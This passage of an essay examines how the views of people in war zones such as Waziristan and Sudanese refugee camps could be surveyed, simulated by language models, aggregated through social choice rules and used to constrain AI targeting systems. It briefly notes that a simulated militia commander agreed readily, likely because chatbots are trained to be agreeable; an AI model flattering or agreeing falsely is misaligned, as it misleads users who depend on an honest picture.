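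In two of the four mistakes, Amina described her family as having more schooling than most refugees had. She said she had been to school, though 77 per cent of the women surveyed had no education, and that her children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, though 54 per cent of households said theirs had not. Two errors are too few to prove anything, but one would expect errors like these if educated people had written most of the text her answers drew on.

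Albrecht also simulated a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that many of the refugees had fled. In conversation with Amina, the simulated commander readily agreed that women needed safe spaces and that children needed schools. Albrecht saw possible common ground in this, but it seems at least as likely that the model agreed because developers train chatbots to be agreeable. If so, a negotiator who practised on it would be badly prepared for a real commander.

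Aid workers and mediators who saw the two personas were uneasy. In *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025), Albrecht reports that one asked why anyone would use an AI creation when millions of refugees "can tell their stories as real human beings". Albrecht wants refugee organisations to be able to change or reject how such systems portray them, and says the systems should not replace contact with people. The working paper nevertheless suggests that simulated answers may be better than nothing where surveys are impossible. Such answers might be useful as guesses, but if refugees have a claim to be heard, correctly predicting the majority's answer does not satisfy it.

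### What a simulated resident of Waziristan would say

Nobody appears to have tested simulated respondents on people from Pakistan's former tribal areas, so what follows is reasoning from the other results.

A model's training text probably includes a lot about drones in Waziristan, but much of it is the disputed studies and commentary by people who live elsewhere. If a researcher asked the model to answer as a displaced elder or lawyer, it might well draw on interviews like Shah's and produce an answer approving of the strikes. If the researcher described someone whose brother was killed by a missile, the answer would more likely resemble the testimony in *Living Under Drones*. The overall result would depend on how many residents of each kind the researcher chose to simulate, and the real proportions are a large part of what the studies disagree about.

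Agreement with a published figure also would not show that a model can stand in for people who cannot be reached. The model could reproduce Shah's 79 per cent, or the 2010 poll's 75 per cent, simply because the figure was in its training text.

Using a language model in place of residents would make gaps in the record harder to notice. The 2010 poll and the law schools recorded little or nothing from women in Waziristan, but a model asked to answer as a woman from Miranshah would still do so fluently. If the model had to choose an option, its answers would also leave out the "no opinion" responses that some residents gave.

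Residents' fear would affect the simulation even though the model itself is in no danger. If reporters quoted residents who condemned drones in public only to avoid suspicion, and developers trained a model on those reports, the model would learn what was safe for residents to say. Questioning the model in private would not change its answers.

A model could still help explain the dispute, since it can compare the studies' samples and questions and name its sources. An answer in the voice of an invented villager hides this information from the reader.

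### Correcting a model with real interviews

Instead of replacing interviews, researchers can use a model's predictions to get slightly more out of them. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, test a method called prediction-powered inference. It needs a random sample of people who have answered the question, and a much larger file that describes people from the same population but lacks their answers. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both. The estimate is then:

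average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − predicted answer) in the sample

Suppose an agency has a register of 50,000 displaced adults and interviews 400 of them about returning home. A language model predicts that 70 per cent of everyone on the register and 72 per cent of the 400 want to return now. In the interviews, only 40 per cent say they do. The model's prediction for the 400 was 32 points too high, so the agency subtracts 32 from 70 and gets a corrected estimate of 38 per cent for the whole register.

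The model was badly wrong in this example, but it can still help if its errors vary less from person to person than people's answers do. If its predictions, once adjusted for systematic error, account for a share *R*² of the variation in answers, *n* interviews combined with those predictions give an estimate about as precise as *n*/(1 − *R*²) interviews alone. With an *R*² of 0.1, the 400 interviews would give the precision of about 444.

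Wei and Zhu found smaller gains when they used language models on American surveys of opinion and health. On average, the best models improved precision by as much as adding less than 3 per cent more respondents would. With that gain, the agency's 400 interviews would be about as precise as 411, and the margin of error would fall from 4.9 points to 4.8. Conventional statistical models trained on real survey answers did better, with gains equivalent to 7 to 12 per cent more respondents. Language models may be more useful for a new question, because they do not need to be trained on earlier answers. For self-rated health, one language model predicted about as well as a conventional model trained on answers from 1,000 people.

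These corrections depend entirely on the real interviews. Wei and Zhu warn that the method does not by itself fix non-response or coverage error, and that very small samples can make it unreliable. The method could not have supplied the views of the displaced Mehsuds whom the 2010 poll missed, because there were no Mehsud answers to correct the model with. It also relies on people answering interviewers honestly. If frightened residents hid their support for the strikes, the correction would pull even an accurate prediction towards their false answers.

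Researchers might save more effort by choosing more carefully which questions to put to people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes a way to divide a fixed number of human answers among several questions before collecting any. An agency could then collect most of its answers on the questions where it expects the model's errors to be hardest to correct.

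### A test worth passing

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers have to validate each method of generating answers for each use and cannot rely on a model's general ability. For war-affected people, a convincing test would be to have the model predict the results of a survey of a displaced population before those results are published.

One possible population would be the families displaced from the Tirah valley. Pashto-speaking interviewers could question a random sample of them in private, including women, about when they wanted to return, what compensation they would accept and who should keep order in the valley. The researchers would choose the model, the language and the wording of the prompts in advance, so that they could not try many set-ups and report only the best. For comparison, they would also collect predictions from aid workers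 who knew the families and use the results of a national Pakistani poll.

To succeed, the model would have to beat both comparisons and come close to the real shares, including the differences between men and women and the share who gave no opinion. It should also get some surprising results right. For example, Gazans were more willing than people in the West Bank to accept the disarmament of Hamas, though an outsider might expect the people under bombardment to be more defiant.

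A model that passed could help an agency draft questions and decide where to send interviewers first, at least for people and subjects similar to those in the test. But *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which itself proposes a better way to simulate surveys, warns that synthetic answers "must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions".

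## How should the answers of a divided community be combined?

Suppose a district has equal numbers of herders, teachers and traders, and all of them honestly tell interviewers how they rank drone strikes, a ceasefire and an army offensive. The herders rank drone strikes first, a ceasefire second and an army offensive last, because artillery kills their animals. The teachers object most to foreign power, so they rank a ceasefire first, an army offensive second and drone strikes last. The traders, whom the Taliban tax, rank an army offensive first, drone strikes second and a ceasefire last.

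Drones then beat a ceasefire by two to one, because the herders and the traders prefer them. A ceasefire beats the army by the same margin, and so does the army against drones. Every option loses to another, so the majority has no overall favorite. Social choice theorists, who study rules for combining people's preferences, call this a Condorcet cycle.

Whoever sets the agenda can decide the result. If officials hold a vote between two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. A pollster who asks only about drones and the army will report that two thirds prefer the army, and one who asks only about drones and a ceasefire will report that two thirds prefer drones. Tahir and Ahmad objected to the choices that researchers offered people in Waziristan. The cycle is a further reason to object, because leaving out an option can change which of the others seems to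 have won.

Cycles cannot arise if everyone sees the options as lying along one line and prefers those nearer to their favourite. The options could be ordered by how much they destroy, from a ceasefire to drones to the army. The herders' and traders' rankings fit that order, but the teachers' does not, because they put the middle option, drones, last. They are judging by who does the killing. If they cared only about destruction and ranked drones above the army, drones would beat both alternatives. Many people in FATA seem to have cared about both destruction and who does the killing, so a cycle there is possible, but the published surveys do not appear to include the full rankings needed to detect one.

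### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, summarise the conditions he wanted a rule to meet when there are three or more options:

1. It works whatever rankings people hold.
2. It puts all the options in order, without cycles.
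3. If everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking puts A above B.
4. Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow showed that only a dictatorship meets all four, meaning that one person's ranking always becomes the group's.

The theorem rules out less than people sometimes suppose. A majority vote is fine when there are only two options, and Condition 1 is unnecessary where people's views fit along a line. The theorem also covers only rankings, so it doesn't apply to a rule that adds up ratings from 0 to 10, though someone using such a rule has to assume that a herder's 8 means the same as a trader's 8. The theorem also doesn't make every result arbitrary. Nearly everyone in the 2010 tribal areas poll thought new schools were important, and any sensible rule would respect that.

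Conitzer and colleagues say the usual response is to weaken condition 4. That leaves many rules to choose from, and they can produce different results even when everybody votes honestly. In their example, 23 voters rank three options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

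Each option wins under one of three respectable rules. A Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The majorities form a cycle: 12 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. The rule discards the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

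Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should therefore choose a rule deliberately and give reasons for it, drawing on 70 years of work on what each rule does. Developers who pool feedback without thinking about how to combine it are still using a rule. Conitzer and colleagues expect a deliberate choice to be fairer, to win more acceptance, and to produce more accurate answers to factual questions, since a varied group is less likely to miss something. The gain in accuracy depends on people's mistakes being partly independent. If a hundred villagers have all heard the same rumour about who died in a strike, their answers are not much better evidence than one villager's.

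### Three rules and one valley

Suppose a region has 60 per cent of its people in a city, 30 per cent in the foothills and 10 per cent in a valley under drone strikes. Policy X allows a strike wherever software locates a militant commander. Policy Y allows strikes only away from houses. Surveys find the following approval:

| | City (60%) | Foothills (30%) | Valley (10%) | Average over everyone | Lowest group | Weighted by exposure |
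|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 70% | 60% | 10% | **61** | 10 | 37 |
| Policy Y | 50% | 55% | 60% | 52.5 | **50** | **56.5** |

The average gives every answer equal weight, whatever the person has at stake. Someone in the city who mildly approves of an action cancels out someone in the valley who may die because of it. This seems fair for a decision that affects everyone to a similar degree, such as the design of a banknote, but much less fair here.

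The lowest-group rule scores each policy by how satisfied its least satisfied group is, then picks the policy with the highest score. Under this rule, no amount of approval in the city can make up for rejection in the valley. The rule also ignores group size, so a hamlet of 20 could block a policy that a million people badly need.

The exposure weights in the last column are 0.2 for the city, 0.3 for the foothills and 0.5 for the valley. They are based on the assumption that people should have more say the more they stand to lose. Most philosophers who discuss who is entitled to a say would probably prefer this to counting everyone equally, but somebody has to choose the weights. With these weights, one valley resident counts as much as five people in the foothills or 15 in the city.

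Y would win with much less extreme weights. If everyone outside the valley counts once, X's lead there is worth 60 × 20 + 30 × 5 = 1,350 points, and the valley's preference for Y is worth 10 × 50 = 500. Y therefore wins if each valley resident counts more than 2.7 times as much as anyone else. A planner can ask people whether a person living under the strikes should count for at least three people who do not. Those who say yes should choose Y, even if they disagree about the exact weight.

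A compromise that gives small groups a modest bonus would not change the result. *Community by Design* (2025) describes voting systems that weight groups by the square root of their size, on the grounds that members of a large group tend to make the same mistakes. Those weights would cut X's lead from 8.5 points to about 1.5.

Floors are closely related to weights. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a planner who wants the highest average welfare but will not let anyone fall below a set level. They prove that, under their assumptions, the planner acts as if the people who would otherwise have fallen below that level had extra weight. In the valley, suppose the planner can use X in some months and Y in others, overall approval is the average across months, and valley approval must not fall below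 40 per cent. The planner can then use X in 40 per cent of months. A planner with no floor who counted each valley resident 2.7 times would find this mixture exactly as good as any other, so the floor has the same effect as that weight.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. When they maximised average welfare, some people ended up worse off than if the system had chosen at random. A floor prevented this but lowered the average, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people. In the valley, the floor's whole purpose would be to protect a few people at some loss to the many.

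*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), on dividing a limited budget of questions between groups, contains a related result. If the groups do not overlap and all their needs can be met together, the weights eventually stop affecting the outcome as a planner's concern for the worst-off group becomes more extreme. So a planner who adopts the lowest-group rule avoids arguing about weights, but only by taking the most extreme position on how much to prioritize the worst-off group.

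None of these rules can determine whether a strike is permissible. Under policy Y, 40 per cent of the valley still do not approve, and their neighbours cannot accept a lethal risk on their behalf. The rules can only help to choose among actions that are already permissible.

### Bridging, and who draws the groups

Bridging applies similar thinking to statements instead of policies. The simplest formula, which Konya and colleagues used with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, is the lowest-group rule again:

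score(*s*) = min over all groups *G* of *a*(*s*, *G*)

Here *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*. Polis, an online voting platform, multiplies the groups' shares instead, as Collective Constitutional AI did. If X and Y were statements, X would score 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.042 and Y would score 0.165. *Community by Design* calls this product a sensible goal but "largely ad hoc", because nobody has derived it from a theory of what makes agreement valuable. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the aim as finding opinions that people both inside and outside any given group would probably approve.

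The result depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose an official divides the region by language, and the valley speaks the same language as the city. The valley makes up only a seventh of the combined group, so approval of X there is 61 per cent; approval of Y is 51 per cent. The foothills are unchanged at 60 and 55. The lowest figure is now 60 for X and 51 for Y, so X wins under the lowest-group rule. Nobody has changed an answer, but the rule no longer protects the valley because the valley no longer counts as a separate group.

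Dividing the population into many small groups causes a different problem. Konya and colleagues warn that when a project divides people by age, sex, religion and so on, a single subgroup can block a statement that would otherwise have won support across the main divide, perhaps only because software wrongly predicted that subgroup's votes. Sampling error makes this worse, because adding more groups can by itself make a statement look divisive. If true approval is 50 per cent in every group and researchers survey 100 people in each, the lowest of three results will average about 46 per cent, and the lowest of ten about 42.

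To reduce this risk, Konya and colleagues made a second list using the Community Notes formula, which doesn't require anyone to name the sides in advance. They kept statements that were popular overall and favoured neither side much. This works when there is one main dispute. It could work badly for the valley, whose residents might agree with the city about the Taliban, the economy and schools, and disagree only about the bombing.

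The other common objection is that bridging favours bland statements, as the peacebuilders' final list partly suggests. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether it favours ambiguous ones. In four sets of votes from Polis, more ambiguous statements did not have higher bridging scores, which is good evidence that bridging does not reward vague wording. But a clear statement can still be bland. "Children should not be killed" is unambiguous, yet it does not help an officer decide whether to fire at a commander who is asleep in a house with children in it.

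### What preference training does with disagreement

To train a language model on people's comparisons of answers, developers usually train a second model to score answers, then train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. The scoring model has no information about who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that, given unlimited data and complete freedom in setting scores, the scoring model ranks answers by their Borda count.

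The scores predict how often each answer will beat each other answer. Training adjusts an answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over all its opponents, matches its real win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their real average win rates, as a Borda count does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American school pupils on university admission. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a scheme for poorer students, but poorer users badly need the information. The scoring model learns that most comparisons favour answers that leave out the grant, so the chatbot stops mentioning it.

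Suppose a chatbot answers questions about roads in a war, and 80 per cent of its users live in safe towns and 20 per cent in mined districts. People in the towns would rate a short answer at 6 out of 10 and an answer with a mine warning at 5. People in the mined districts would rate the short answer at 0 and the warning at 10. The warning has the higher average, 6.0 against 4.8, but the short answer wins 80 per cent of comparisons because a comparison shows only which answer a person prefers, not how much it matters to them.

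Pooling comparisons can also let irrelevant details decide the outcome. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that a Borda count is sensitive to near-copies. In the cycle of herders, teachers and traders, all three options tie with an average win rate of one half. If the training data contains the argument for an army offensive in two different wordings, each of the other options is compared with the army twice. A ceasefire beats the army two times in three, so its win rate rises to 56 per cent. Drones lose to the army two times in three, so their win rate falls to 44 per cent. The ceasefire now wins, only because the case for the army was paraphrased. This is a realistic danger because language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours,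 but developers must decide how similar two answers have to be to count as neighbours.

They also describe a stranger failure, in which a scoring model ranks one answer above another that every annotator preferred. This can happen because a real model uses the same settings for all answers, so it cannot score each one independently. Such a ranking violates unanimity, the least controversial of Arrow's conditions.

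Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much satisfaction this can cost. They define distortion as the highest average satisfaction anyone could have achieved, divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case. It depends on a number β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

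(β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β) / (1 − *e*^−β)

At β = 5, a person who thinks one answer is perfect and the other worthless picks the perfect one 99.3 per cent of the time. The formula then gives 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only about 40 per cent of the achievable satisfaction. For large β, the worst case for standard training is at least about twice as bad as the worst case for the best method. It can be far worse when developers also keep the model close to its original behaviour, as they normally do.

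An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. In the three-way cycle, it would give each answer a third of the time. This might be acceptable for a chatbot that explains policies, since every group would sometimes hear its own view, but not for choosing between a ceasefire and an offensive.

Systems that can recognise their users may do better still. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single model to serve many overlapping groups, with the same guarantee for each group as Nash learning gives for the whole population. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single policy would have been 1.08 times as good as their method and 1.28 times as good as Nash learning. The road chatbot could use this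 approach to show mine warnings only to people in mined districts. A drone operator could not tailor a strike in this way, because the decision to strike a house applies to all the neighbours, whether or not they approve.

The scoring model could also record disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, using comparisons in which some people had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. An ordinary scoring model rated the harmful answer higher on 25 per cent of a set of trick requests. When the researchers ranked answers by the bottom of the range, the share fell to 13 per cent, with only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. A developer could use such ranges to find answers that some group considers terrible, and then ask that group why.

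Interviewers who manage to reach a displaced family should also ask each person more than one question and keep each person's answers together. If half of a village chooses drones over the army and half chooses the army, the villagers may be bitterly divided or may hardly care, and one comparison per person cannot show which. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain conditions.

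### Showing disagreement instead of settling it

A language model does not always have to pick a winner. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can reflect a divided public. Asked whether the people of Waziristan were right to oppose American drones, such models would behave quite differently:

- **An Overton pluralistic model** would set out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. Someone has to decide what is reasonable, and a careless model can present a fringe view as half of a debate.
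- **A steerable model** would answer from whatever perspective the user chose, such as that of a displaced elder. It can easily turn that elder into a stereotype.
- **A distributional model** would give each answer as often as the population does. If it followed the 2010 poll, it would oppose the strikes in about three quarters of conversations and support them in about a fifth. Someone has to choose the population, and a harmful opinion will appear as often as people hold it.

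Sorensen and colleagues present evidence that standard training can make models worse at matching the spread of opinion in a population. For questions about a war, the Overton approach seems the best of the three, especially if the model adds how many people hold each view and the evidence for those numbers. A distributional model would give each user one opinion without indicating that it was sampled from a range. Overton models have also become easier to build. An earlier system used several models, each representing a community, and another to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views.

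A targeting tool has to act, so it cannot respond to disagreement by presenting a range of perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that random variation is also undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that representing disagreement does not determine what to do about it. Weighting groups by population, weighting them equally, seeking consensus and protecting the worst-off express different moral priorities, and in high-stakes settings the choice among them may need public or institutional justification.

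### Lies and threats

People who know the rule may answer strategically. In the example with 23 voters, C wins the Borda count by 25 points to B's 24. Suppose two of the nine voters who prefer B falsely put C last. C falls to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins with 24. If all nine do the same, A gets 29 points and wins, though it is the option they like least. Voters can therefore gain by lying, but they need some knowledge of how other people will answer.

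The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from rankings, never uses chance, and lets at least three options win, then either one person dictates the result or someone will sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. Ratings have the same problem, because people can exaggerate.

With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Neither does choosing a person at random and doing what that person wants, however many options there are. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary preference training comes close to one of these safe cases if the system only chooses between two options and people's answers are perfectly consistent. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that annotators can gain by misreporting when there are more options.

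Choosing someone at random has a serious drawback in a war. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that average welfare under such a lottery can fall to almost nothing compared with the best possible outcome. The worst case arises when a small group feels very strongly and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. They did not find this pattern in their four datasets, which covered subjects such as kidney allocation and food donations, but it fits a war in which a small valley population is under air strikes that most people in a large city mildly approve of.

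Rules that protect the worst-off can also be manipulated. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a training method meant to help the least satisfied annotator can reward lying. It also proves that a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, do unlimited damage to the results of existing methods. In the regional example, city residents who wanted X could pretend to disapprove of Y. If they lowered the city's stated approval of Y from 50 per cent to below 10, the lowest-group rule would choose X.

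All these results assume that people choose their own answers. A resident who fears the Taliban may give the answer the Taliban demand, however well the rule rewards honesty. Suppose 60 per cent of the valley's residents support X and only 30 per cent support Y, because they want the militants gone. The militants force them to report 10 per cent support for X and 60 per cent for Y. With exposure weights, honest answers would have given X a score of 62 and Y a score of 41.5. The dictated answers give X 37 and Y 56.5, so the militants have chosen the policy.

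Under the simple average, the militants could not have changed the result by threatening people in the valley, because X scores at least 60 and Y at most 56.5 whatever the valley answers. That is a poor reason to return to the average, since the valley's honest answers could not change the result either. The more weight a rule gives to the people in most danger, the more an armed group gains by controlling their answers. This is an argument for spending the most on privacy and indirect questioning in the places with the most weight.

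The people who run the survey can cheat as well. Officials who have seen the answers can pick the groups and weights that produce the result they want, as the language example showed. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and floors holds a lot of power. They add that ordinary training already contains hidden weights, which depend on who did the labelling. Officials should at least publish the groups, the weights and the rule before interviews begin.

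### Deciding when the answers are uncertain

Most rules for combining answers treat approval figures as exact, but a survey in a war zone gives at best a range. A planner can account for this uncertainty by checking whether the same policy wins at every value in the range.

Suppose the valley's reported approval is 10 per cent for X and 60 per cent for Y. After allowing for refusals, missing families and fear, as in the bounds on the 2010 poll, the researchers conclude that the true figures lie between 5 and 25 per cent for X and between 45 and 70 per cent for Y. Assume that the figures for the city and the foothills are accurate. With exposure weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, Y wins whenever its approval in the valley is more than 11 points higher than X's. The combination least favourable to Y is 45 per cent for Y and 25 per cent for X. Y still leads by 20 points in that case, so the planner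 can choose Y without knowing the exact figures. Checking the extreme combinations is enough because the score is a weighted sum, which means Y's lead is smallest at one of them.

The weights are uncertain too, and a planner should test them in the same way. If each valley resident counts five times as much as anyone else, Y needs a gap of 27 points to win. The reported gap of 50 is large enough, but the least favourable gap of 20 is not. A planner who is unsure which weights are right therefore cannot yet say that Y wins. The planner needs either a narrower range for the valley or an agreement on how much its residents should count, and interviewing more people in the city would not help.

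Often no policy will score highest across the whole range, particularly if the researchers suspect coercion. One approach is to compare how badly each choice could turn out. If the valley's reported answers are true, choosing X gives a weighted score of 37 when Y would have given 56.5, a loss of 19.5 points. If the militants dictated the answers and the valley really prefers X by 60 to 30, choosing Y gives 41.5 when X would have given 62, a loss of 20.5. A planner who wants to minimize the worst-case loss should choose X, though the difference is only one point.

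Gölz et al. and Halpern et al. instead measure loss as a ratio, and take the worst case over all the preferences that could have produced the answers. By that measure, a planner who wrongly chooses X could have done 1.53 times as well, and one who wrongly chooses Y could have done 1.49 times as well, so Y is slightly safer. Both measures of risk are reasonable, but they disagree about which choice is safer, so they don't settle the planner's decision. It would be better to find out whether the militants dictated the answers, for instance by privately interviewing people who have left the valley.

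Some default policy has to apply until a survey settles the question, and the choice of default can matter more than the rule for combining answers. If an air force carries on with policy X until a survey proves that the valley rejects it, every family that refuses to answer or can't be reached helps to keep the strikes going. If it must stop until a survey proves approval, the same missing answers protect the valley from missiles but may leave it to the militants. In most cases the default should be whichever option is easier to undo, which usually means holding fire. This changes when militants are about to attack the village, because waiting may then kill people too.

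## How could the answers bind an AI system, and how could asking do harm?

Even if a planner combines a district's answers fairly, nothing changes until someone with authority over the system accepts the result. The answers bind the system only if the people who run it must follow them even when they would rather not. Residents' values could enter at six points, and different people control each one.

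| Entry point | What residents might ask for | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to deploy | No AI targeting in their district | The government, the legislature that pays, and the military command |
| Forbidden targets | No strikes on schools, funerals or councils | The command that keeps the no-strike list |
| Required confidence | More certainty before software recommends a target | The commander, and the engineers who test the software |
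| Warnings | Notice in Pashto, from a source people trust | The command, or the aid agency that sends alerts |
| A model's written principles | No calling the dead "militants" without evidence | The developer, and customers who can go elsewhere |
| Complaint and compensation | An explanation, an apology, a payment | The government that used force |

### What armies and developers do now

The US Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction to all American forces, requires commands to have a process through which civil society groups and aid organisations can propose places for no-strike lists. Commands also set how certain they must be about a target, and commanders may require more certainty than the law does. After an attack harms civilians, the response should reflect consultation with the people affected "when appropriate and practicable". The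 command makes the final decision in each case, and the instruction creates no rights enforceable in court.

Much of this system has since stopped working. An evaluation by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives in its plan for reducing civilian harm, and had stopped funding a shared data system for tracking such harm. US law requires the Pentagon to give the public a way to report civilian casualties. Airwars tried to report casualties from the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026, but the responsible command had no way to handle the report, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Pentagon sent Airwars to its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had shrunk from 40 staff to nine during 2025.

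Every top commander whom Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled in 2025 wanted to keep the civilian protection programme intact, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it. The next month, however, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, though it had co-founded the effort (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

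The centre has developed an AI assistant that analyses information about civilians near an operation. In an army exercise, it reportedly cut the time these assessments took by 97 per cent. A fast assessment can still rely on an old record, as the targeting of the school in Minab did. Such a tool could also use residents' knowledge of where and when people gather, if somebody collected it.

Some other governments are doing more about redress. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that the Dutch defence ministry disclosed in 2026 that it had apologised and offered compensation for an air strike on a university building in Mosul a decade earlier. Britain has paid £32 million for more than 6,600 cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan, an average of about £4,800 per case. Nigeria's air force announced a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm in 2025,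 and Somalia adopted a national policy in April 2026. It is too early to tell whether either will change much.

No government appears to have asked people in a conflict zone whether it should deploy an AI targeting system there. Jungherr and colleagues describe the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models as a clash between civilian AI governance and the state's control of security policy. The people whom the models might help to target had no say in that dispute. A developer can change a model's written principles without an army's permission, so those principles are probably the easiest place to incorporate affected people's answers. But neither Anthropic, for its public constitution, nor OpenAI, for its exercise, set out to recruit people living through a war.

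Giving residents a say in how they are warned would also be fairly easy. The law of war already requires armies to warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. Residents could choose the language and channel of these warnings without learning about planned operations. There seems to be no published case of an army or aid agency letting residents make this choice for an AI-based warning system.

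Residents could even help set the required level of confidence. Suppose they judge that killing an innocent man is 19 times as bad as letting a militant escape. If the software gives a probability *p* that a man is a militant, the expected harm of firing is 19 × (1 − *p*), and the expected harm of holding fire is *p*. Firing has the lower expected harm only when *p* is above 95 per cent. If they judge the killing 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. The calculation assumes nobody else is in danger, and that about 95 of every 100 men whom the software rates at 95 per cent really are militants. The farmer who demands a trial would refuse to name any ratio.

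### "Never strike a gathering of elders"

Suppose the residents of North Waziristan agree that nobody may ever strike a gathering of elders (a jirga). A programmer might first write this as "never recommend a strike on a jirga". The attack at Datta Khel on 17 March 2011 shows how that rule could fail.

Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law reconstructed the attack from the accounts of nine witnesses, survivors and relatives, and from other investigations. Some 40 men, including government officials, local tribal police and 35 maliks, had met at an open bus depot to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. They sat in two circles about 12 feet apart. Four men from a local Taliban group had reportedly joined them because the elders could not settle the dispute without the group. A Pakistani brigadier said the maliks had told the local army post about the meeting ten days earlier. At about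 10:45 a.m., a missile hit one of the circles. At least one more followed, and at least 42 people died.

An unnamed US official described the group as heavily armed men, some of them "clearly connected" to al-Qaeda, who had all behaved like militants. To follow the programmer's rule, software would have to tell a jirga from a militants' meeting, and from the air both can look like armed men sitting in a circle. They differ in who called the meeting and why, which a camera cannot show. The army post had been told some of this, but either it did not pass the notice on or the notice did not stop the strike.

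The rule also leaves open whether a jirga loses its protection when militants attend. In Datta Khel, excluding the Taliban would have left the dispute unsettled. Mislabelled records could also cause errors. The law schools cite a New York Times report that the Obama administration counted all men of fighting age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. If developers trained software on records labelled this way, it would learn to classify a meeting of elders as a meeting of combatants.

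A better rule would protect gatherings by default:

1. Treat any gathering of ten or more people as protected unless there is specific evidence that it is a military one.
2. Do not count guns, or the presence of a wanted man, as evidence of this.
3. Check again immediately before firing, including against any notice the elders have given.
4. Require an officer who overrides the rule to record the reasons for an independent inspector.

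This rule would have forbidden the strike on the evidence that officials made public, though they may have had more. It also changes which software errors are dangerous. Suppose drones watch 200 jirgas a year and the software recognises 95 per cent of them. Under the programmer's rule, the other ten have no protection. The better rule protects any gathering that the software cannot identify, but if the software wrongly classifies 1 per cent of jirgas as military, two a year still lose their protection unless an officer notices the mistake.

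That officer may trust the software too much, a tendency known as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested this by giving West Point cadets and members of the public advice from an algorithm or a human analyst in an imagined targeting task. The cadets' training appeared to make them more likely to use the advice appropriately, but the study could not prove that it was the cause.

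Militants could exploit the better rule by meeting under cover of a jirga. Interviewers should explain this and ask residents whether they still mean "never". Some might allow an exception for a militant commander about to attack a village, while others might prefer to accept that danger. Advance notice is also risky, because the Taliban could use a list of planned jirgas to find elders to attack. A neutral body could keep the list and tell a military command only whether a particular place was protected at a particular time.

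The Pentagon's instruction would not have prevented the Datta Khel strike even if it had existed in 2011, because it does not apply to the CIA.

### Can a secret operation follow a public rule?

A commander who consulted a village before attacking a militant there would also warn the militant. This is a good objection to letting residents approve each strike, but it does not apply to agreeing on rules with them beforehand or to explaining and compensating for harm afterwards.

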